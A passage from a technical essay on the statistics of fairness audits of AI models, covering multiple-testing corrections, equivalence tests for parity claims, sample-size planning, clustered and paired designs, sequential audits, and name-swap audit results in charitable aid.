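| 6 | 0.0450 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

One gap is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. The third gap misses its own Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off but still counts as significant because the fourth meets its cut-off.

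The choice of correction matters less when an audit finds many clear gaps. For example, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) lists 368 demographic effects in its supplement. Chance alone would have made about 18 of them significant before correction, but 281 were, and 276 remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg and 222 after Holm.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared four models' exam answers in 18 subjects under personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant type. Only five of 720 comparisons were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction. At the usual 5% threshold, 720 tests of a model that treats all personas alike should produce about 36 false positives, so five is suspiciously few. The tests' actual false positive rate was probably well below 5%, which can happen when two personas give different answers to only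 a handful of questions. If so, the tests would also have missed many real differences.

### When nothing survives correction

Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 35% power at the Bonferroni threshold for 36 tests. The auditor would need about twice as many cases to restore 80% power.

This may be a reasonable trade-off for avoiding false accusations. But the correction also makes it easier to report that "nothing survived correction", which a reader may take as evidence of parity. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 55% of another in all 36 comparisons, with 200 independent cases per group in each. After a Bonferroni correction, the audit would find no significant gap in any comparison about 59% of the time. A model with no disparities would get the same result about 95% of the time.

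A developer can also weaken a finding by adding comparisons. A gap with a p-value of 0.004 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests but not for 36, even though the evidence for that gap is the same.

A single test of all groups together has a similar weakness, because it can miss a gap that a separate test would detect. Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair to several groups if the data are consistent with every disparity being exactly zero. Their test statistic must stay below 3.8 for one group, but it can reach 18.3 for ten. If one of ten separate groups has an observed gap of three standard errors, that group would fail on its own, with a p-value of about 0.003, but it adds only about 9 to the joint statistic. If the other nine groups have no true disparity, they also add about 9 by chance, so the model passes more often than not.

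Applying a Bonferroni correction to confidence intervals makes parity harder to show. For 95% confidence that 36 intervals all contain the true disparities, each interval has to be about 63% wider. Wider intervals are less likely to exclude zero, but also less likely to fit inside an equivalence margin.

### When every group has to pass

A developer who claims that a model treats every group alike has to show that every disparity is within the margin. This requires an equivalence test for each group, and all of the tests must pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

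*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; journal version 1982) showed that this rule needs no correction for the number of tests. In Berger's example, a buyer needs upholstery fabric that meets nine standards, including ones for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each standard at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine.

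If the overall claim is false, at least one property fails its standard. The buyer then accepts the fabric only if the test of that property wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other eight tests can only make acceptance less likely. TOST applies the same rule.

The difficulty is power. If ten independent equivalence tests each have 80% power, the chance that a model with no disparities passes all of them is

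$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

Suppose an auditor compares ten groups with one reference group of the same size, and each test has 80% power. A model that treats all the groups alike then has about a 24% chance of passing all ten tests, compared with about 11% if the tests were independent, because sharing a reference group makes the results correlated. For the model to have an 80% chance of passing ten independent tests, each test needs about 98% power, which takes about 1.8 times as many cases as 80% power does.

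The rule's chance of a false claim can also be much lower than 5%. Berger's worst case is one property that just fails while all the others are so good that they are certain to pass. Berger noted that this cannot happen when a standard has both an upper and a lower limit, as an equivalence margin does. If one of ten groups is exactly at the margin and the other nine have no disparity and each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance of a false claim is about 0.7%.

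Drug regulators accept this loss of power. Many of them require a generic drug to match the original on both total absorption and peak concentration in the blood, according to Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025) in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*. Boulaguiem and colleagues warn that testing each outcome separately becomes overly conservative as outcomes are added, and they propose an adjustment that recovers some of the lost power. But an auditor who can easily generate more prompts may find it simpler to collect more data.

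### Declaring individual groups equivalent

Correction is still necessary if the auditor tests several groups and then names the ones that passed. If ten groups are all exactly at the margin and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one group equivalent is about 40%. A developer who advertised only the successful results would therefore often make a false claim.

The Bonferroni correction also works for equivalence tests if the auditor divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Selvaraj and colleagues, for example, compared an insurer's tool across four characteristics and called it consistent on three of them. Correcting for four comparisons would turn each of their 95% intervals into a 97.5% interval. The widest interval for those three characteristics would still reach only about 3.2 points, well inside the five-point margin.

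Bonferroni is unnecessarily strict when an auditor compares every pair of groups. Lauzon and Caffo (2008), in *A Novel and Simple Rule of Thumb for Multiplicity Control*, considered a study of cell survival under seven conditions, which gives 21 pairs. They noted that two groups whose true gap is at least twice the margin will almost never pass an equivalence test by mistake, so only pairs just outside the margin need a correction. If the seven groups are spaced one margin apart in a line, there are six such pairs. They therefore proposed dividing 5% by the number of groups minus one. In the cell study, four pairs passed under this rule but not under Bonferroni.

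The rule is too lenient for four or more groups. If three of seven groups have one survival rate and the other four have a rate exactly one margin higher, 12 pairs differ by the margin, but the rule allows for only six. Caffo, Lauzon and Röhmel's *Correction to "Easy Multiplicity Control in Equivalence Testing Using Two One-Sided Tests"* (2013) replaced the divisor with $k^2/4$ for $k$ groups, or about 12 for seven groups. Davidson and Cribbie found in simulations that combining this divisor with a stepwise procedure such as Holm's gives more power without raising the error rate above 5%.

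Neither shortcut helps in the common audit design that compares each group with a single reference group, such as White men. This design has only $k - 1$ comparisons, and each could be at the margin, so the auditor needs the full Bonferroni or Holm correction.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less suitable here. *An equivalence test between features lists, based on the Sorensen–Dice index*, which compares lists of genes, uses the Holm correction for up to a few tens of comparisons and suggests controlling the false discovery rate for larger numbers. The latter may suit a search for similar gene lists, where further experiments can catch a mistake. But if a parity claim is wrong for one group in twenty, that group can be left without further scrutiny.

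### Certifying and flagging

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed separate procedures for clearing groups and for accusing a model of treating them badly. They define a group's disparity as the difference between its average on some measure and a target:

$$\epsilon(G) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid G] - \theta.$$

Here $L$ might be 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ might be the overall false alarm rate. The groups can overlap, so one audit can cover women, people under 25 and women under 25.

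Certifying a group starts with bounds that hold for all groups at once. The auditor uses the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new datasets from the existing one with replacement. In each new dataset, the auditor records how far every group's disparity has moved from the original estimate, adjusts for the group's size, and keeps only the largest movement. After perhaps 500 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest movements, $t^*$, gives a lower bound for each group:

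$$\hat{\epsilon}(G) - t^*\,\frac{\hat{s}(G)}{\hat{P}(G)^2}.$$

$\hat{P}(G)$ is the group's share of the data, and $\hat{s}(G)$ is a scaling factor. Without this factor, the bounds for small groups would be too wide to be useful. The factor makes the allowance for error shrink with the square root of the group's size, as an ordinary standard error does, except in very small groups. Upper bounds work the same way. In large samples, there is a 95% probability that every bound is correct. The bounds are tighter than Bonferroni's because the bootstrap accounts for overlap between groups.

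The auditor can also set a tolerance and certify a group only after rejecting the hypothesis that its disparity exceeds that tolerance. This is an equivalence test that controls the family-wise error rate, so in large samples the chance of wrongly certifying one or more groups is at most 5%.

Flagging starts from the opposite presumption, that the group's disparity is within the tolerance. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group and applies Benjamini-Hochberg, as Tang and colleagues do with their tolerance-based test. Cherian and Candès choose the weaker guarantee for flags because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate.

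The guarantees are only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with a 10% limit, where the groups were almost exactly at the tolerance, the chance of a false certificate was 14.5% with 100 records, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. Certificates also require a lot of data. In another simulation, the method certified 14.5% of the groups that deserved a certificate with 100 records and 71% with 1,600. Flagging was more cautious than necessary when Cherian and Candès tested models that predicted Californians' incomes. Well under 10% of flags were false, because few groups were exactly at the tolerance.

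They also audited COMPAS, using records of 6,781 defendants and dozens of groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The procedure flagged younger Black defendants. It also flagged nearly every other group under 25, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

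Then they turned to the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, the measure that COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, had used to defend it. As Tang and colleagues later did, they found a higher share for Black defendants than for White ones, by at least 1.87 points with 90% confidence. The procedure flagged women, women under 25 and White women under 25 as more than five points below average on this measure, meaning that a high-risk rating was less likely to be right for these groups.

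Cherian and Candès also calculated simultaneous 90% intervals for smaller groups, and wrote that the results validated Northpointe's claim of parity for several groups of Black defendants. But they did not state a tolerance for this comparison, and simultaneous intervals for many small groups are especially likely to include zero. Their own certification procedure would have required the intervals to fit within a stated tolerance.

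### Intersectional groups

A model can treat men and women alike, and Black and White people alike, while treating combinations of race and sex very differently. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Its model approves 80% of Black women and White men, but only 40% of Black men and White women. The approval rate is 60% for each race and each sex, so separate audits by race and sex would show no gap.

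Auditing every combination solves this problem but quickly leaves too little data for each one, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) point out. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 10,000 applicants would give an average of 250 in each. If the approval rate is 60%, a 90% interval for the gap between one such group and everyone else extends about 5.2 points either side of the estimate. No group of that size could pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin, even without a correction. Bayesian estimates that borrow information from larger groups can help, but they require further assumptions.

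The choice of null hypothesis can matter more than the correction for multiple comparisons. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) examined the common practice of calling bias intersectional when a model treats a combination of identities worse than either identity alone. If a model attributes three extra points of anxiety to women and four extra points of depression to Muslims, and the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman will be five points from the baseline in straight-line distance, further than either identity alone. In synthetic data with no interactions between identities, a standard test of this criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations. A test for departures from the sum of the identities' separate effects wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

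To correct for 738 tests, they used a method similar to Cherian and Candès's. They generated 2,000 datasets with no interactions and recorded the largest standardised departure in each. They counted a combination as significant only if its departure exceeded 95% of these maxima. They also planted disparities of known size to compare the new test with the old criterion. The new test detected 84% of them, while the old criterion detected 32% after they corrected its null hypothesis.

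Rahul and colleagues then asked 13 open models to rate 10,000 fictional Indian people on personality and mental health questionnaires. On average, 3% of the combinations showed an interaction, most consistently combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. The lack of an interaction in the other 97% is not evidence of equal treatment, because the model in the example above would also show no interaction, even though it treats a Muslim woman quite differently from the baseline.

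The main audit also left out 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status because each described fewer than 50 of the fictional people. In a separate experiment that changed only the identity labels on otherwise identical people, the researchers found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. If they had reported only the main audit, readers might have assumed that caste and class did not interact.

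### Choosing the family

The number of tests in a family depends on the claim. If a developer says that a model treats groups alike in hiring, lending and medical triage, the tests from all three domains belong in one family. If the developer makes a separate claim about each domain, and a reader relies on only one, three families may be justified. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* corrected for the number of pairs within each kind of persona, because the researchers did not intend to compare across kinds. This correction is defensible for separate conclusions about sex, ethnicity and migration, but too lenient for a general claim about any kind of bias.

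Auditors have a lot of freedom in choosing measures. *Fair Enough* (2021) counted between 16 and 45 fairness metrics in popular software toolkits and found that metrics often disagreed markedly. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), one metric stayed near zero while another showed measurable disparities between subgroups for the same models, though the researchers could not always calculate the second metric.

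*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to exploit this freedom. A developer can choose one metric and report only the attributes on which the model looks fair, or try several metrics and report the most favourable one. The paper treats the first as a form of p-hacking, the practice of running many analyses and reporting only the ones that worked, and recommends the usual protections against multiple comparisons. For a parity claim, those protections have to apply to the equivalence tests, because correcting the tests for bias would only make it easier for the developer to find no significant difference.

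The wording of the prompt is another choice that can affect the result. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models to judge statements using five questions with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of this was random variation. In a smaller matched sample, 10.5% of answers changed on average across three different wordings, compared with 6.3% across three repeats of one wording. Still, each model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings. A developer who tried all five could report the one with the smallest gap. An auditor can prevent this by choosing one wording in advance, averaging over all of them, or requiring the model to pass under each.

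A developer whose claim rests on finding no significant gap benefits from including more comparisons, because the correction for multiple testing becomes stricter. If every group must pass an equivalence test, the developer benefits from including fewer, because there are fewer tests to fail. The auditor should therefore choose the comparisons before seeing the results. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their 36 planned contrasts and reported later extensions separately.

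*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a protocol for a study of AI and medical students, sets out a detailed plan for multiple testing. It names two primary hypotheses, one of them tested for non-inferiority against a stated margin, and applies the Holm correction to both. The 36 pairwise comparisons among six AI models and three groups of people form a separate family with its own correction.

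### What a report needs to disclose

Readers cannot interpret "no gap survived correction" without knowing how many tests the auditor ran, including unreported ones. The report should list the groups, measures, models and prompts, state which combinations the auditor treated as one family and when the auditor chose them, and name the correction. It should also give the minimum detectable effect at the corrected threshold. An audit designed to detect a five-point gap with 80% power in a single test can detect only gaps of about 7.2 points or more with the same power after a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests.

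Reporting the estimate and uncorrected interval for every comparison lets readers check whether small gaps all point in the same direction, which they couldn't see from a list of non-significant results. Readers can use the uncorrected 90% intervals to check whether all groups are within a margin, but they need corrected intervals if they pick out particular groups.

The report should name the groups that were too small to test and give their sizes. If an auditor tests 30 of 40 groups and all 30 pass, the developer can claim parity for those 30 but has no evidence about the other 10.

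## How much data a claim of equal treatment needs

An auditor can estimate before an audit how many cases it will take. To detect a difference between two groups of equal size, the number of cases per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[a(1-a) + b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the true rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The square bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary. The 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, because an estimate falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the auditor needs about 1,530 cases per group.

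To show equivalence within a margin $M$ when the true gap is $\delta$, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,[a(1-a) + b(1-b)]}{(M-|\delta|)^2}.$$

The denominator is now the distance from the true gap to the nearer edge of the margin, and 1.645 is the usual TOST cut-off. If the true gap is zero, the model can fail at either edge, so the auditor can allow only a 10% chance of failure at each, which changes the 0.84 to 1.28.

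| Goal | True rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a five-point gap | 60% and 55% | 1,530 |
| Show equivalence within five points | 60% and 60% | 1,640 |
| Show equivalence within five points | 60% and 58% | 3,320 |
| Show equivalence within five points | 60% and 56% | 30,000 |
| Show equivalence within one point | 60% and 60% | 41,000 |

Showing equivalence therefore takes little more data than detecting a gap the size of the margin, but only if the true gap is zero. An auditor who assumes a gap of zero when planning and collects 1,640 cases per group has about a 53% chance of showing equivalence if the true gap is two points, so it is safer to plan for a small gap.

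### Interval width and minimum detectable effect

Planning by interval width avoids guessing the true gap. For a 90% interval that extends $w$ either side of the estimate, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{1.645^2\,[a(1-a) + b(1-b)]}{w^2}$$

cases per group. With rates near 60% and a $w$ of 2.5 points, this is about 2,080, and the model will pass a five-point test if the observed gap is below 2.5 points. With fewer than about 520 cases per group, the interval is wider than the margin and no result can pass.

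If the number of cases is fixed, the auditor can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.80 standard errors. With 200 cases per group and rates near 60%, that is 13.7 points, before any correction for multiple tests. If there were no true gap, the narrowest margin the same audit could meet with 80% power would be 2.93 standard errors, or 14.3 points. The two figures are close, so the minimum detectable effect is a good rough guide to the margin an audit can support.

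Power calculations should use a gap that would matter, chosen in advance. Some researchers instead calculate power after the study from the gap they observed, but this "observed power" only restates the p-value. In the earlier example of 800 résumés, the p-value of 0.26 corresponds to an observed power of 20%, as it would in any two-sided test of this kind, whatever the sample size. Observed power can also make strong evidence of parity look weak. If an audit with 40,000 cases per group finds a gap of exactly zero, the 90% interval extends only about 0.6 points either side of zero, yet observed power is 5%, the lowest possible value.

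### Unequal groups and other measures

Groups are often unequal in size, and many fairness measures use only some of the cases. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total sample $n$ when a share $p_1$ of it comes from group 1:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[\sigma_1^2/p_1 + \sigma_2^2/(1-p_1)\right]}{(\tau - U_{tol})^2}.$$

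Here $\tau$ is the gap the auditor expects and $U_{tol}$ is the tolerance. For selection rates, $\sigma^2$ is $a(1-a)$. For the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model approves, the auditor computes the same expression from that rate and divides it by the share of people who are qualified. If 40% are qualified, the auditor must sample 2.5 times as many people as the number of qualified people the audit needs.

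The total sample is smallest when each group's share of it is proportional to the group's $\sigma$. For selection rates of 60% and 55%, this means almost equal groups and about 3,060 people in all. If one group makes up 7% of the population and the auditor samples at random, the total rises to about 11,900. Oversampling the small group avoids most of this increase.

Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether Americans earn over $50,000 and compared its results for Black and White people. The required total sample size was 855 for selection rates, 1,379 for true positive rates, and 846,671 for negative predictive value, the share of people with a "low income" prediction who really have a low income. The last figure is so large because they set $\tau$ to the observed gap, which was only 0.3 points. They warn that the numbers are only illustrative. An auditor who considers a 0.3-point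 gap harmless has no reason to collect enough data to detect it.

Their null hypothesis is that the model is within the tolerance, so the test can show a violation but not parity. They note that a company's internal auditors might prefer to swap the hypotheses. The denominator would still be the squared distance between the expected gap and the tolerance, as in the equivalence formula above.

### Rare harms

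These formulas work poorly for rare events. If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in any of its test conversations, the usual standard error is zero, as if the auditor knew the rate exactly. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be before a clean result became implausible. The chance of no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

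which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Bounding a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single event raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the auditor would then need about 4,700 trials.

If 3,000 trials with no failures in each of two groups bound both failure rates below 0.1%, the gap between the rates is also below 0.1 percentage points. But one rate could still be many times the other, and detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% with 80% power requires about 47,000 trials per group.

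### What counts as one observation

All these calculations assume independent cases. An auditor who runs the same prompt a thousand times learns mostly about that prompt. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose between physicians, repeated each choice five times. Depending on the model, 73% to 99% of the repeats gave the most common answer. Prompts built from one template, or from one applicant's profile, are also likely to get similar responses.

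Statisticians call such related observations a cluster. If each cluster has $m$ observations and the correlation between two observations in the same cluster is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose an auditor reaches 1,650 cases per group by running 33 prompts 50 times each, with different prompts for each group. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5 and the 1,650 answers are equivalent to about 65 independent ones. The 90% interval then extends about 14 points either side of the estimate, instead of the 2.8 points the auditor would calculate by treating all 1,650 cases as independent. The auditor needs more prompts, because even an unlimited number of runs of the same prompts would be equivalent to only 66 independent answers.

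Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by testing a small model on school maths problems. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. These tests measured one model's accuracy, but comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way.

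Design effects vary widely. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each coding task 13 times and had design effects ranging from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 13 runs gave barely more information than one. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgements, had 8,387 scores but based its power calculation on an effective sample of 870. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which had about two billion data points, averaged the scores for each entity before testing, so its sample size was the number of entities.

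More data can make a confidence interval less likely to include the true value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines evaluations in which one language model grades another's answers. The usual standard errors ignore the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, and in two applications they were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. As the number of answers grows, the interval shrinks around an estimate that still contains the grader's error.

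Repeated runs still help reduce random variation in the model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which separates this variation from differences between questions. The formula works equally well for one model given two versions of each prompt. In the paper's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the same variances, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

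Auditors often reduce variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness of its answers. Miller advises against this unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model would shortlist a résumé 80% of the time under one name and 70% under another. At temperature zero it would normally shortlist both every time, and the ten-point gap would disappear from the audit. For simple yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can instead read the model's probability of answering "yes", if the developer makes it available.

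### Pairing

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 different résumés to a model, each under two names:

| | Shortlisted under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortlisted under name A** | 550 | 50 |
| **Rejected under name A** | 20 | 380 |

The model shortlists 60% of the résumés under name A and 57% under name B. Treating the two sets of decisions as independent samples gives this three-point gap a p-value of 0.17 and a 90% interval from −0.6 to 6.6 points. The result establishes neither a statistically significant difference nor equivalence within five points.

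McNemar's test uses only the 70 résumés whose outcome changed with the name. If the name made no difference on average, about half of these changes would favour each name. The statistic is

$$z = \frac{50-20}{\sqrt{50+20}} \approx 3.6,$$

with a p-value of about 0.0003. The other 930 résumés do not affect it, because the model treated each of them the same way under both names. McNemar's test is still a test against zero, so a parity claim needs the paired confidence interval. This runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points. The auditor can now conclude that the model favours name A, and that the gap is smaller than five points.

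Pairing can greatly reduce the data needed. If 7% of outcomes change with the name, equally often in each direction, an auditor needs about 240 résumés to show equivalence within five points with 80% power, and about 6,000 for a one-point margin. Without pairing, those figures were 1,640 and 41,000 per group.

Pairing and repeated runs work best together, because random variation between answers can also make the two outcomes in a pair differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares two models on 164 coding questions. Without pairing or repetition, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains when the systems are more alike, and testing one model on two prompts that differ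 only in a name is about as close a comparison as possible.

In a hiring study, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 ratings of profiles under Black names and 600 of the same profiles under White names. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so the standard error of the difference between two independent samples would have been about 0.076 points. Their analysis compared names on the same profiles and had a standard error of 0.023 points. Without this pairing, they would have needed about 11 times as many ratings to get the same standard error.

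Their result for yes-or-no hiring decisions appears even more precise, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of 0.47. One would get that standard error if the decision differed in just one of 600 pairs. But the decisions concerned only 12 profiles, and a name is most likely to matter for applicants near the cut-off. Even if the name had no effect on any of 12 randomly chosen profiles, it could still affect up to 22% of similar profiles, by the same calculation as for rare harms. The result is therefore much less precise for applicants in general than for those 12 profiles, a limitation Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

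### Clustered errors and random effects

When a design contains clusters, the auditor can use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each cluster. Miller found that these were 3.05 times the ordinary standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times on a maths test with each question in several languages. Resampling whole clusters has a similar effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resampled whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

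Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On a set of coding tasks, similar intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects. They never contained it when the tasks came from one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu got much better results by estimating $\rho$ from separate pilot data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

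A mixed model instead includes random effects, which estimate how much outcomes vary between profiles, names or prompts. The interval can then account for the chance that other profiles and names would have given different results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, recommends this approach and applies it to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

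The choice between these methods can change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran also had models rank applications in sets of four. For 150 such sets, a mixed model gave a 95% interval of −0.15 to 0.20 rank positions for the difference between Black and White names. Clustering by set gave −0.09 to 0.13, which is about a third narrower. When they later collected 12,000 more ranked applications, the mixed model's interval became five times wider than the original, even with four times the data. Each name belonged to only one race, which made the effect of race hard to separate from the effects of particular names. They switched to clustering by set for all the ranking data to make the intervals comparable, but this method doesn't account for differences between names. An auditor should choose the method before seeing which one gives the narrower interval.

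For complicated designs, simulation is more reliable than a sample-size formula. The auditor generates artificial data with a gap of known size and realistic clustering, analyses them the way the real audit will, and counts how often the test succeeds. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, advises this for mixed models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers simulations for cases where two models tend to succeed on the same questions.

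### Small groups

The usual (Wald) interval can be badly wrong for a small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a test that chooses its method based on how many people the model selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses a Wald interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate whose prior treats every combination of the four underlying shares as equally likely. The test reports a violation if the 95% interval excludes zero.

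The researchers calculated both intervals for a model that predicts high incomes, comparing each group with everyone else:

| Group size | 95% Wald interval (points) | 95% Bayesian interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald interval for the group of two is far too narrow. When a model gives everyone in a group the same prediction, the estimated variance within the group is zero, so the interval includes no uncertainty about that group's rate. The Bayesian interval is much more realistic, but it depends heavily on the prior. With one alternative prior, based on the training data, it ran from −24.0 to 1.4 points. For the two larger groups, the choice of method makes little difference.

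They also calculated how large a group must be for the test to be able to find a disadvantage. If the model rejects half of all people, the test can find a disadvantage in a group of ten only if the model rejects at least nine of them. If the model rejects 90% of all people, the group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 the model must reject everyone.

These limits apply to tests against a gap of zero, and showing parity takes much more data. Even if an auditor knew everyone else's selection rate exactly, a group with a rate near 60% would need about 260 members to have any chance of passing a five-point equivalence test, and about 820 for 80% power. A Bayesian analysis does not remove the need for more data, because for a group of 12 the probability that the gap lies within the margin would be low. Leaving small groups out, as New York's hiring rules sometimes allow, does not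 remove it either, so the auditor has to find or generate more cases.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A very large gap might show up within a few hundred cases, so a fixed sample of several thousand can be wasteful. But an auditor who keeps testing and stops at the first favourable result will make too many false claims. Checking an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, for example, raises the false positive rate to about 14%.

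Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed an audit with a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap between groups. After every query, the audit compares the best-fitting explanation with a gap beyond the tolerance to the best-fitting one with a gap within it. It reports a violation if the data are at least 16 times as likely under the larger gap, and declares the model compliant if they are at least 4.75 times as likely under the smaller one. The result is inconclusive if the audit reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of data before meeting either threshold.

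They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict high incomes, comparing men and women. The table shows the results for one type of model when the auditor could see only its decisions:

| Data and measure | Gap in the full test data (points) | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census data, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California data, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
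| Adult census data, true positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| California data, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

The savings were large only when the gap was far from the tolerance. Access to the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, reduced the average number of queries for the 9.2-point gap from 2,349 to 708, but that version tests a gap in average scores instead of decisions. A fixed sample gave the right answer in at least 95% of runs. For true positive rates in the Adult data, however, the fixed sample could not be wrong, because it used all 3,362 available cases and the researchers had calculated the correct answer from those same cases.

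The stopping rule is less suitable for a parity claim, because it demands much stronger evidence for a violation than for compliance. A 4.75-to-one ratio means the observed gap is roughly 1.77 standard errors inside the tolerance. In a single test, a model exactly at the tolerance would reach this about 4% of the time, but here the rule is checked after every query, which gives the model more chances to pass. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates. None of their audits cleared a violating model, but the smallest violation they tested was 7.5 points, well beyond the tolerance. A developer who wants to claim parity should at least swap the two thresholds.

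*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, which control the error rate no matter when the auditor stops. An e-value is like the winnings from a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. To support a parity claim, the auditor would bet against the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the margin.

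## What name-swap audits of decisions have shown

Name-swap audits rarely include an equivalence test, even though submitting the same file under several names makes one fairly easy to run. Vohra and Ravikiran ran such tests in their September 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, to check whether a surprising result about charitable aid also holds in those domains. They took their equivalence margins from the study that reported that result.

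### Requests for charitable aid

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. The names on the requests signalled the claimant's race and sex. Depending on the format, a model rated one request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among several requests.

The ratings slightly favoured minority claimants. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14), Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, though the interval just included zero, and Lukk found no effect for Black claimants. The same models appeared to favour Asian claimants in the ratings and penalise them in the rankings.

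These data support the conclusion that treatment differed for all three groups in the ratings and for Asian claimants in the rankings. The other two ranking results are inconclusive because Lukk did not test them against a margin. Lukk describes the overall bias as low because no model's average gap exceeded 0.08 standard deviations, but warns that a low score does not guarantee unbiased decisions.

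### Hiring, lending and triage

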